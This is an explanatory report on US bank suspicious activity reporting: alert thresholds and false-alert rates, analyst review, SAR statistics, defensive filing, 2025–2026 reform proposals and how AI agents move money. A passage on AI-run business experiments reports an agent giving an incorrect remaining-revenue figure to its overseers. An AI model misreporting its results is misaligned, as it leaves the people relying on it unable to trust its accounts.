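The caterer's receipts are well over the threshold, at 4.2 standard deviations above the mean:

> ($62,000 − $20,000) ÷ $10,000 = 4.2

Suppose that in that month, 20 of the 10,000 businesses received money the bank ought to report. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Reportable customers flagged, out of 20 | Other customers flagged, out of 9,980 | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
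|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (2 standard deviations) | 14 | 439 | 453 | 97% |
| $50,000 (3 standard deviations) | 12 | 150 | 162 | 93% |
| $60,000 (4 standard deviations) | 8 | 50 | 58 | 86% |

At $50,000, the rule flags only 1.5% of the customers who have nothing to report. But those customers outnumber the others by about 500 to 1, so 93% of the alerts are false. The example assumes that 150 customers with nothing to report are over the threshold, rather than the 13 or so that a bell curve of receipts would give, because a few small businesses usually earn far more than the rest.

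Raising the threshold to $60,000 would save the analysts 104 reviews a month, but the bank would miss four more reportable customers. No threshold in the table catches all 20, because a launderer who keeps his receipts near $20,000 looks like an ordinary customer.

A bank also can't tell from a peer group alone whether a transaction is normal for a particular customer. A caterer who has always earned $62,000 a month would exceed the group's threshold every month. The bank could avoid this by also comparing her with her own profile, but then a slow, steady increase might never set off an alert.

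### How many alerts are false

Published false-alert rates are similar to those in the table. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites Lannoo and Parlour for rates of about 95–98%, and *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) cites Han and colleagues for a rate above 90%. Both figures come from earlier work, not from the papers' own measurements.

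A "false" alert here generally means one that an investigator dismissed, so the rates depend on banks' judgment. If an analyst believes a forged invoice and dismisses the alert, a correct alert goes into the statistics as a false one.

Some systems do much better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who knowingly or unknowingly move criminal money through their accounts. With the older rules, 61% of live alerts were useful, which implies about 39% were false. A new model raised the useful share to 89%. Mule accounts may be easier to find because they show more distinctive signs than accounts that merely receive surprising payments.

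Software can also look better in tests than it will be in practice. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) used synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious, far more than in a real bank, and cautions that a larger share of alerts would be false if suspicious accounts were rarer. If 2,000 of the 10,000 food businesses at the caterer's bank were reportable instead of 20, the same $50,000 rule would flag 1,200 of those 2,000 and 120 other businesses, and only 9% of its alerts would be false.

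Banks can add a second model that sorts the alerts before anyone reads them. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules, then tested a model that automatically closed the alerts least likely to matter. A separate team checked the closed alerts. On another bank's data, the model in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* removed 80% of false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones. At those rates, the caterer's bank would have 30 false alerts to review instead of 150, but the model might also remove one of the 12 true ones.

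Badly chosen rules cause other errors. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a rule that flags cash only when a customer's daily total exceeds $10,000. Such a rule misses the very common trick of depositing slightly less to avoid a cash report. Banks should therefore test their rules before using them and periodically afterward, and have someone independent check that the software works.

### The analyst's review

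The analyst starts with the alert and the caterer's file, which may include notes from account opening and earlier alerts. The bank may also have written guidance on interpreting warning signs. As *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes it, the analyst can close the alert as explained, keep watching the account, or escalate the case for deeper investigation.

In the caterer's case, he soon sees that the $42,000 transfer caused the alert. According to its website, the sender organizes business conferences. This makes an innocent explanation more likely, but nothing yet connects the payment to a catering job. If she bought far more food than usual and hired extra staff over the next few weeks, the payment was probably for a large event.

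Analysts can focus too narrowly on the payment that caused the alert, as some did at UBS. They may also lack information that a colleague has. Many banks investigate fraud and money laundering in separate departments, and the fraud team might already know that the conference company is fake. Under the manual, these departments should keep each other informed.

Watching the account for longer is sometimes sensible. Analysts interviewed for *Detection, Attribution, Narration* suggested doing this for a few weeks when an account showed warning signs but had only small transactions, because such accounts often went on to show harmful activity. But if the bank already has reason to suspect that the caterer's transfer is reportable, the time limit for filing has started, and further watching won't pause it.

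### Asking the customer

The obvious next step is to ask the caterer about the payment, but banks have worried that doing so could reveal a SAR. When regulators sought ideas on payment fraud in 2025, commenters asked how much a bank could tell a customer whose transactions it might report or had already reported.

On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and four federal banking regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which confirms that banks may generally ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds. A bank may also ask who is behind a transfer, request documents that help it understand the customer, and tell the customer that it's restricting or closing the account because of suspected fraud.

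A customer who knows the rules might guess from the facts the bank discusses that it has filed a SAR, but the agencies don't count discussing those facts as revealing one. The bank can therefore ask the caterer what the $42,000 was for and request the contract. It shouldn't tell her that her answer will determine whether it files a SAR.

The agencies' statement clarified existing law, so it gives banks no new duty to question customers. It does make it harder for a bank to cite secrecy as its reason for not asking. According to *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), from the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry, banks that act on an account typically tell the customer very little.

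### What counts as a good answer

The clause doesn't list documents that a bank must accept. What an analyst should want depends on the customer's story. Some reasonable examples are:

- for business income, a contract or invoice that matches the payer, amount and date
- for an inheritance, a letter from the lawyer handling the estate
- for the sale of a house, the closing statement
- for a family gift or loan, a signed letter and some evidence that the relative had the money
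- for savings moved from another bank, a statement from that bank

Suppose the caterer sends an invoice that names the company that paid her and lists 1,400 conference lunches at $30 each, for a total of $42,000. Because she wrote the invoice herself, the analyst might also ask for the organizer's order or her receipts for the food. An invoice for "services" would be much less useful, even if the total matched the payment.

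The bank must judge how much evidence it needs, since the explanation only has to be reasonable. Demanding a contract for every $6,000 payment would annoy honest customers and take analysts' time away from more unusual cases. For a small payment from a regular client, the client's name and the caterer's past invoices may be enough.

If she doesn't reply, she may be busy or think the bank's email is a scam, so her silence isn't evidence of a crime. But it doesn't explain the payment either, and FinCEN criticized UBS for closing an alert after a UBS branch failed to answer an investigator's question. The bank can phone her or keep looking for other evidence. If it still has no reasonable explanation, the analyst should recommend a report based on what the bank knows.

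The bank would be wise to give the customer a deadline for answering, because regulators expect it to finish its review in a reasonable time. It doesn't have to freeze or close her account to file a report, and she may never notice that anything happened.

### The decision and the report

The analyst's findings typically go to an officer or committee that makes the final decision. Under the manual, a bank that uses a committee should have a clear way to settle disagreements. The decision makers may see only the analyst's summary, so they can easily repeat his mistakes. If he writes "customer confirmed the event" but doesn't mention that she sent no documents, they may think her explanation is better supported than it is.

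If the bank decides not to file, it doesn't have to write down why. FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed this in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which is more lenient than the manual's advice to record specific reasons. They added that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to keep a record. A note that the caterer's invoice matched the transfer could save the next analyst a lot of work.

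If the bank files a report, it should explain what happened and why it considers the activity suspicious. For a report under the clause, it makes sense to include what the bank expected from the customer and how it looked for an explanation. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of the transactions, but the manual warns against writing only "see attachment" in the narrative.

The bank may also need to update the profile. If the caterer now regularly works at conferences, raising the expected figure would prevent an alert every time an organizer pays her. The same change could hide suspicious payments if an employee made it only to reduce alerts. The manual therefore recommends clear rules on who can change a profile, and changes generally need approval from the bank's BSA compliance officer or senior management.

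If unexplained payments continue after a report, the bank still has a duty to report suspicious activity. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that banks report ongoing activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat this as a requirement. The 2025 answers made clear that banks don't have to carry out a separate review after filing if their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch such activity. A bank that still follows the optional schedule files its first report by day 30 and a follow-up covering the next 90 days by day 150.

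## How widely banks file under the clause in practice

Financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million new SARs in 2025, a record. The form has no field for which of the rule's triggers applied, so nobody can count exactly how many reports banks filed under the clause. The closest measure is how often filers check the box for transactions with no apparent economic, business or lawful purpose. That box was the second most common choice for banks and credit unions in 2025.

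### The number of reports

Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an accounting firm's summary of FinCEN's statistics, reports 4.105 million filings in 2025, 8% more than in 2024. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of these.

The total leaves out follow-up reports on activity an institution has already reported. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* tool counts identification numbers, and institutions file follow-ups under the original report's number. *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026), a Thomson Reuters Institute article, estimates that follow-ups add about 15% and corrected reports another 5%. By that estimate, institutions sent FinCEN about 4.9 million reports in 2025.

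FinCEN's annual review lists 4.8 million reports for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The two periods overlap by nine months, so timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 700,000. The review probably includes follow-up reports on continuing activity. Banks and credit unions account for most of the gap, which makes sense because they can see whether activity continues in the accounts they hold.

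By the review's count, filings rose about 12% in three years, from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Growth since the 1990s has been much steeper. In *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act*, Nojeim (1999) told Congress on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that institutions had filed 110,000 SARs in the form's first eighteen months, or about 73,000 a year. Banks and credit unions now file about 30 times as many each year. Nojeim attributed 48,000 of the early reports to the new duty to report suspicious transactions. That is about 32,000 a year, twice what FinCEN had predicted in 1996.

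FinCEN (2023) found that ten filers submitted about 52% of all SARs in fiscal 2022. According to Butler, the average community bank files fewer than one a week, while the largest institutions file more than 500 a day. A rise in the national total may therefore mean only that a few very large banks changed their software or policies. The statistics are also a poor guide to what a small bank would do about the consulting company.

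### The box for transactions without a purpose

According to Forvis Mazars, the box accounted for 9.04% of filings by banks and credit unions in 2025. Only "suspicion concerning the source of funds" ranked higher, at 9.08%. Next came transactions below the cash-reporting threshold (8.65%), suspicious wires and other electronic transfers (8.15%), and check fraud (7.46%). Check fraud had ranked first in each of the previous three years.

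The 9.04% is probably a share of all boxes ticked, not of all reports. A bank can tick several boxes on one form, and many do. The activity types in FinCEN's annual review total about 8.4 million across 4.8 million reports, and these are only broad headings with more specific boxes under them.

If the percentage is a share of all ticked boxes, the number of reports with this box ticked depends on how many boxes banks tick per report on average. The table applies several assumed averages to the 2.193 million reports.

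| Average boxes ticked per report | Reports with the no-purpose box | Share of bank and credit union reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 396,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 595,000 | 27% |
| 4 | 793,000 | 36% |

The first row also applies if 9.04% is a share of reports. So banks and credit unions used the box at least 198,000 times, and quite possibly two or three times that many.

FinCEN's downloadable rankings of suspicious activities by industry and state count each box separately, so they don't show how often a bank ticked this box and no other. That figure would be more informative, because a bank that ticked only this box had probably found neither an explanation nor a sign of a particular crime.

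A tick means that the bank saw no purpose in the transaction, but there may have been one. The bank also may not have had to report the transaction, since the statistics include voluntary reports. A tick doesn't mean that the bank relied on the clause, either. A bank that suspects check fraud might tick this box too, because depositing a forged check has no lawful purpose, even though the rule's first trigger already covers the proceeds of crime.

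Banks can also rely on the clause without ticking this box. The form has a separate box for transactions out of pattern for the customer, so a bank relying on the part of the clause about a customer's normal activity might tick that one instead. The statistics could therefore overstate or understate how often banks use the clause.

Even so, the two boxes that banks check most often both describe something the bank doesn't know. Anthony (2026) complained to Congress that a common reason banks report a customer is that they are unsure where the money came from. Both boxes would apply to the consulting company, whose bank can't tell why so many people are paying the company or how it earned the money.

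### Why banks file when in doubt

Defensive filing means reporting a transaction mainly to avoid criticism or a penalty for not reporting it. Banks risk penalties for missed reports, but the law protects them when they report needlessly. Nojeim criticized this imbalance in 1999. Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-laundering program, told Butler, "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much."

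A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. A bank that only wants to minimize its own costs should file if the chance of a penalty for not filing is above this level:

> Break-even chance = (cost of filing − cost of recording a decision not to file) ÷ loss from a missed report

All the dollar amounts in this table are assumptions. The loss includes the penalty, lawyers' fees and the cost of reviewing old transactions.

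| Situation | Cost of filing | Cost of recording a decision not to file | Loss from a missed report | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank writes a detailed memo when it doesn't file | $250 | $150 | $100,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Bank writes a short note instead | $250 | $25 | $100,000 | 0.225% (1 in 444) |
| Short note, and smaller penalties | $250 | $25 | $20,000 | 1.125% (1 in 89) |
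| Short note, and AI drafts the report | $50 | $25 | $100,000 | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |

In the first row, the bank saves money by reporting a transaction even if it is 99.8% sure that nobody would penalize it for not reporting. This is true almost regardless of whether the report would help anyone.

The bank also doesn't pay for an investigator's time or the customer's loss of privacy. Suppose these add $775 to the cost of each unnecessary report, and that a missed report really does $100,000 of harm. In the second row, the extra cost of filing would then be $1,000 instead of $225, and reporting would be worthwhile only above a 1% chance. Reports filed at a chance between 0.225% and 1% would benefit the bank but cost more than they were worth overall.

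Actual penalties can be far larger than $100,000. In October 2026, the Treasury announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*). At $250 each, that would pay for 4.8 million SARs, more than all the new reports filed nationwide in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the risk because part of the money was for alleged sanctions violations, and a bank rarely loses that much over one decision. Still, the risk of a large penalty helps explain why a compliance officer with a doubtful case would rather file.

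The Alpine case qualifies Richards's point. The court penalized a firm for template reports that left out important facts, so a bank can be penalized for reporting badly. That gives banks a reason to write better reports, but little reason to file fewer.

Butler expects AI agents to increase filings over the next two to four years, because a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. The last row of the table shows why cheaper reports might have this effect. But AI could also find explanations that a hurried analyst would miss, such as a public announcement of the conference where the caterer worked. Richards is skeptical and expects AI to increase the number of reports without improving them.

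Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarizes a letter of June 9, 2026 in which lawmakers complained to FinCEN that enforcement was pushing banks toward "liability mitigation" instead of finding real risks. The lawmakers put the financial sector's BSA compliance costs at $59 billion a year. That figure covers much more than SARs, so it can't be used to work out the cost of a single report. No one knows what share of reports is defensive, because a defensive report looks like any other.

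### Whether the reports help investigators

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, published a survey of 19 of its members. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among those that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies about their use of BSA reports. It estimated in 2020 that about 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

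These results are compatible, because most investigators may use some reports even if most reports never lead to a call to the bank. The 4% figure understates use, since an investigator can read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The banks that supplied the figure would benefit from lighter rules.

According to FinCEN's annual review, authorized users made almost 64 million searches of BSA data in fiscal 2025, about 61 million of them through other agencies' own systems. This count shows that agencies consult the data, but not how often they find something useful.

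Figures from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators are more informative because they separate reports that started a case from reports that merely existed. In fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one BSA report in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. SARs started 89.3% of those investigations, or about 10% of all investigations.

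The first percentage may be a weak measure of usefulness, because someone who handles a lot of cash will probably appear in a routine cash report whether or not the report helps catch him. The 10% figure is better evidence, since a SAR led to each of those investigations, but it leaves out cases in which a SAR provided an important detail later. FinCEN also reports a 98% conviction rate for cases involving BSA filings, but gives no rate for similar cases without them.

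The share of active FBI investigations linked to SARs or cash reports ranged from 15% in the international terrorism program to 48% in the organized drug crime program. Across the five programs FinCEN lists, FBI subjects appeared in about 20,000 SARs that year, or roughly 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed. Most reports clearly had nothing to do with those subjects, but the 0.4% doesn't measure how useful SARs are, because many other agencies use them and a report may matter only years later.

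FinCEN also surveyed people who search its database. About 1,400 responded, and 90% of them said the data helped them identify new leads. The respondents were probably a small minority of users, since FinCEN trained 15,300 users that year alone, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

None of these studies separates reports that rest on the clause from reports of suspected check fraud or other crimes. A report that a customer received $40,000 for no visible reason could be less useful than average because the bank can't point to a crime, or more useful if investigators learn from it about someone they had never heard of. Butler similarly points out that after 12 years of special reports on marijuana businesses, there is still no clear public account of what those reports achieved.

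### The case against reporting unexplained transactions

In 1999, Nojeim called the clause "extraordinarily broad" and argued that many, if not most, innocent transactions of $5,000 met it. He reasoned that such a transaction is unusual for most customers and that the bank usually doesn't know the reason for it. His examples of such reasons were a graduation, a first car, a marriage and a death in the family.

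He had a point about the wording, because the clause makes an innocent customer reportable if the bank can't find an explanation for the transaction. But he treated every $5,000 payment as unexplained. The purpose of a payment to a car dealer is largely clear, and a bank must also have some reason to suspect the transaction. Banks didn't read the clause his way either, or they would have filed far more than 48,000 reports in eighteen months.

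The privacy objection applies even if the clause is read more narrowly. Investigators can search the reports without a warrant or a subpoena. In 1999, 59 law enforcement agencies and every US attorney's office had electronic access. Today, 464 agencies, including regulators and national security agencies, can use FinCEN's search tool. The Fourth Amendment gives customers little protection because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that they have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records their bank keeps.

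In December 1998, bank regulators proposed "Know Your Customer" rules that would have required banks to determine each customer's normal transactions and report suspicious departures from them. More than 250,000 comments opposed the rules and slightly over 100 supported them, and the regulators withdrew the proposal within months. The part of the clause covering transactions unusual for the customer stayed in force throughout, and since 2018 the customer due diligence (CDD) rule has required banks to gather similar information.

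Nojeim suggested telling people about a report on them if no criminal investigation had used it within a year. This would let innocent customers correct mistakes, but it would also alert some criminals, since an investigation can easily start more than a year after the first report.

Customers can also lose their accounts. The GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the southwestern border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. That doesn't prove SARs caused the closures, and some of the customers may have been criminals. But investigating repeated alerts costs a bank money, and closing a small account may be cheaper. The consulting company could lose its account this way even if every payment was legitimate.

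### The case for reporting them

Defenders of broad reporting argue, as FinCEN did when it wrote the rule, that weak clues become useful in combination. The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual law enforcement awards in fiscal 2025 drew on 16,172 BSA reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of about 437 reports per case. Agencies nominate their best cases, so these aren't typical, but they show that investigators sometimes build a case from hundreds of reports, many of which may have looked trivial to the people who wrote them.

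FinCEN can also use the reports to study a type of crime. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN identified about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity linked to cryptocurrency investment scams in 33,904 reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025. A single bank might have seen only one transfer, such as a retired customer sending $15,000 to a stranger.

FinCEN also argued in 1996 that a single bank rarely sees enough to judge whether a crime has occurred. For example, if the consulting company's clients were fictitious, the evidence might be at the payers' banks.

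This is a good reason to let banks report without naming a crime, but not a reason for them to report every transaction they can't explain. Each extra report makes the database more complete, but it can also give investigators more to sort through, depending on how they work. An agent who reads new reports looking for leads has to get through all of them, while one who searches for a suspect's name never sees the irrelevant ones.

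Treasury officials accept at least part of the critics' case. In FinCEN's October 2025 announcement of new guidance, Under Secretary John Hurley said that SARs should give law enforcement the most useful information, not overwhelm the system "with noise" (FinCEN (2025)).

### The October 2025 answers

FinCEN and the federal banking regulators jointly issued that guidance on October 9, 2025, as answers to four questions. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2025), a law-firm blog, the answers clarified expectations that had led to defensive filings.

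The first answer concerns structuring, the crime of splitting up cash deposits to avoid the report that banks must file above $10,000. FinCEN (2025) and the regulators stated that an amount near $10,000 doesn't by itself require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the report.

Suppose a bakery deposits about $9,400 every Monday because that is what it takes in over a weekend. Its bank doesn't have to report these deposits, but it would have to file a report if the owner asked a teller about the $10,000 limit and then split the takings from a $14,000 weekend into two deposits.

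This could affect many reports, since transactions below the cash-reporting threshold were the third most common category in 2025, but it does little to narrow the clause. A student with no known income who deposits $9,400 in cash every week may not be trying to avoid the reporting requirement, but the bank still needs a reasonable explanation for the money.

Banks may file follow-up reports less often because of two answers. Richards points out that the published totals wouldn't fall, because they never included follow-ups.

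The last answer, that banks needn't document a decision not to file, matters most for the clause. If explaining that decision takes nearly as long as writing a report, a bank may as well file. In the table above, replacing the detailed memo with a short note more than doubles the break-even chance, from 0.1% to 0.225%. The bank would then file less often, but it would still report many transactions that were almost certainly harmless. Some banks may also keep writing long memos in case an examiner asks.

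The answers expressly leave the law unchanged. They came out less than three months before the end of 2025, so that year's totals can't show whether the answers reduced filing.

### The 2026 proposals on enforcement

Since 2020, FinCEN has been trying to make anti-money-laundering programs focus on useful information. On April 10, 2026, it published a proposed rule to reform them, and the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed matching changes.

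Under the proposal, as FinCEN summarizes it, a bank that had properly set up its program would face certain supervisory or enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in carrying it out. Regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of these actions. Banks could move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones.

The Federal Reserve didn't join the April proposal but put forward its own version on July 7. According to Morrison Foerster, that version would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

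If the consulting company's bank had a sound program, looked into the payments and wrongly accepted the owner's explanation, its mistake would probably count as isolated. If the bank's software ignored every payment under $1,000, so nobody ever reviewed them, the failure could be systemic. The proposals would give banks more room for honest mistakes when judging explanations, and might reduce defensive filing by making a single missed report less risky for the bank.

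The proposed limit may have less effect than banks hope. It concerns programs, so the duty to file and the separate penalty for willfully failing to file would remain. Banks would also have to trust future examiners to treat a missed report as isolated. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether the changes would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

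Both sets of proposals were still pending in late October 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

### Proposals to raise the minimum amount

The April proposal left the $5,000 minimum alone. The lawmakers who wrote to FinCEN in June were "deeply disappointed" by this, according to the letter on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) website. Others have put forward specific figures:

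- The STREAMLINE Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would raise the $5,000 minimum to $10,000 and the $2,000 minimum to $3,000, as ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) reports. The Treasury would adjust them for inflation every five years.
- ICBA (2025), a trade association for community banks, asked the Treasury in December 2025 for a $10,000 minimum.
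- U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a House bill, would raise the cash-reporting threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and also update some SAR minimums.

The Treasury could act without a new statute because FinCEN set the SAR minimums by regulation. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) notes that FinCEN may propose changes to reporting thresholds and processes. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, assured lawmakers in July that senior Treasury officials were discussing them.

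Treasury Secretary Bessent has suggested that the reporting minimum take into account how long a bank has known its customer, PYMNTS reports. A bank that has handled a farmer's account for 20 years knows his usual activity much better than a new customer's, so a higher minimum for him would lose less information. A five-month-old consultancy would presumably not get the higher minimum.

A higher minimum would remove many small cases without making the clause clearer. With a $10,000 minimum, a bank would no longer have to report an isolated $7,000 payment it couldn't explain, but it would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable explanation for a $12,000 payment.

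The clause was unchanged as of August 2026. Morrison Foerster's third-quarter review lists no amendment to the SAR rule. The November CDD proposal, as described in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), would also leave the clause unchanged.

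## How AI-run accounts work and what a bank can see of them

An AI system can't open a US bank account in its own name. The customer has to be a person or a legal entity such as a company, and the bank must check that customer's identity. But the bank's files may contain nothing about the software that starts the payments.

### Four arrangements

In late 2026, AI agents handle money in four main ways. The last involves a private key, the secret number that authorizes payments from a cryptocurrency wallet.

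| Arrangement | Legal customer | Who can start a payment | Reporting institution that sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses its owner's bank login or card | The owner | The owner and the agent | The owner's bank or card issuer |
| Agent acts for a company | The company | The agent and anyone else the company authorizes | The company's bank |
| Agent uses a wallet at a cryptocurrency exchange or payment firm | The person or company that opened the wallet | The customer, and the agent within any limits the customer sets | The exchange or payment firm, if the BSA rules cover it |
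| Agent holds its own private keys | None | Any person or program that has the keys | None, unless the money reaches an exchange, bank or similar firm |

The simplest arrangement is a personal AI assistant with access to its owner's account. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, describes a consumer whose assistant checks her balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. The bank already knows this customer, and the agent isn't a new one. Gorelov warns that under federal rules on electronic payments and credit, the bank may not be liable for losses that an authorized agent causes.

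The consulting company is an example of an agent acting for a business. The owner opened the account, so the bank knows who she is, and she gave the agent the means to pay. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, announced a platform for this, called Pion, in September 2026. Pion lets people hand a business over to agents that can use email, a phone, a web browser and banking services, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It is a research preview with a waiting list.

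At an exchange or payment firm, the customer typically gives the agent an access code and can limit how much it spends. An exchange that holds its customers' coins is usually a money services business. The clause for those businesses has a lower reporting minimum than the one for banks, and it has no test of whether a transaction is normal for the particular customer. The customer's bank sees only transfers between the exchange and the customer's bank account.

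### Wallets with no institution behind them

An agent that holds its own keys can send and receive cryptocurrency without a bank or an exchange. Nobody has opened an account, so no institution has checked who is behind the wallet. Institutions also have no duty to file a SAR on payments that don't pass through them. US law doesn't recognize an AI system as an owner of property, so the coins presumably belong to whoever set up the agent.

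The payments are often public, because most cryptocurrency networks let anyone look up a payment's amount, time and two wallet addresses. But the record doesn't contain names, and nobody has to ask what the payment was for. If the wallet holds stablecoins, the issuer can see them move, but the proposed stablecoin rule wouldn't require it to report payments just because it can see them.

Institutions see the money when it enters or leaves the regulated system. Suppose an AI agent earns $40,000 in cryptocurrency. Its owner sells the cryptocurrency through an exchange and sends the dollars to her bank. The exchange and the bank must each decide whether the part they handled is suspicious. Neither handled the original earnings, so both depend on the public record and whatever the owner can show them.

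FinCEN once planned to collect more information at this point. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* reports that in December 2020 the agency proposed requiring banks and money services businesses to verify customers' identities and submit reports when those customers dealt with self-held wallets. CryptoSlate gives the thresholds as $3,000 for keeping records and $10,000 for reporting.

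The Treasury listed the proposal as withdrawn in its 2024 regulatory agenda, but FinCEN (2026) gave formal notice only on October 5, 2026, when it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda. It also withdrew a proposal on mixing, which combines many users' coins to make them harder to trace. In November it dropped a third proposal, which would have required institutions to collect and pass on identifying information for much smaller cross-border transfers and extended the requirement to cryptocurrency (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

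None of these proposals had taken effect, so FinCEN's withdrawal of them did not change what institutions had to do. The wallet proposal would have left the gap open, because it covered only transactions that a bank or money services business handled. It would have given investigators more information about money entering and leaving self-held wallets, but no institution would have had to report payments between two such wallets.

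### What AI-run businesses have earned

Developers have published several experiments in which AI models ran small businesses with real money. The amounts were small, and most of the businesses lost money.

For *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave them better tools and added a second agent as chief executive. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, shows that weeks with losses largely stopped.

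The sums were still tiny. In one message, the chief executive agent reported revenue of $408.75 for the day and $2,649.20 so far toward a quarterly target of $15,000. It said $12,287.25 remained, but the correct figure is $12,350.80. A bank that asks an AI-run business about its income may get its answer from an agent like this one, so it would be wise to check the answer against invoices.

The shop was only partly AI-run. Anthropic gave the agent no way to make payments, so that it had to check with a person before every purchase. The agents were also about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, but they canceled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

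In 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped run the office shop, leased a store in San Francisco and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Luna wrote Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business* after 13 days, listing the bank account among the tools it could use and describing revenue as growing. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. Some of the $40,000 may have paid for stock, but the article described the store as empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

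An AI-run café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the charges for using the AI model equal or exceed the café's revenue.

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs began testing whether AI models can make money. It had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card and an account with Stripe, which processes card payments. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. The results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a combined loss of $2,742, on revenue that Faisal puts at $825.91. The loss doesn't include the cost of running the models.

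Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon made the other, for $128. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, but it lost the least money because it spent so little on advertising.

The business with the highest revenue sold funeral programs and took in $338. At that pace it would take in about $16,000 in five months, while the consulting company received about $896,000, so these experiments wouldn't help the company's bank explain receipts of that size.

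They aren't good evidence that such receipts are impossible, either. Andon Labs gave the 15 businesses barely three days to find customers, and the shops sold snacks and gifts, though today's models are much better at software work. Someone who earns a lot with an AI agent has little reason to publish her accounts. Models are also improving quickly, so a bank can't infer much from a loss in 2025 or 2026 about what a newer model could earn.

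### What reaches the bank

For an ordinary transfer, the bank sees the amount, the time, some details of the other party and sometimes a short description. If the customer or her agent uses the bank's website, the bank can also record the IP address and the type of device. The bank doesn't see the instructions given to the agent or the emails the agent used to find a client and agree on a price.

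Card sales can reach the bank with even less detail. A processor such as Stripe usually combines many buyers' payments and sends the seller regular payouts. If all the consulting company's clients paid by card, its bank might see about 150 daily deposits averaging nearly $6,000, all from the processor. The bank would have to ask for the company's sales records to learn who the clients were. But the company receives many small payments directly, so the bank has information about the payers and can check whether they look like buyers of software consulting.

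The bank may not see all of a business's costs. Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers at Luna's store (Fortune, 2026), so their wages needn't come from an account that the agent manages. An owner might also pay for the AI model with a personal card. In either case, the business account would understate the cost of running the business.

A bank is perhaps most likely to notice an AI agent through login records. A session might come from a data center instead of the owner's phone, or a user might fill in a payment form in half a second. Those signs suggest that software was involved, but they don't show who decided to make the payment, and ordinary accounting programs also log in automatically. If the owner connects an outside service through a channel the bank provides for this purpose, the bank at least knows which company has access.

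The bank's fraud team usually handles strange logins, so login records may not reach other staff who need them. An analyst reviewing the consulting company's deposits might not know that software logs in to the account 300 times a day.

### Labels that identify an agent

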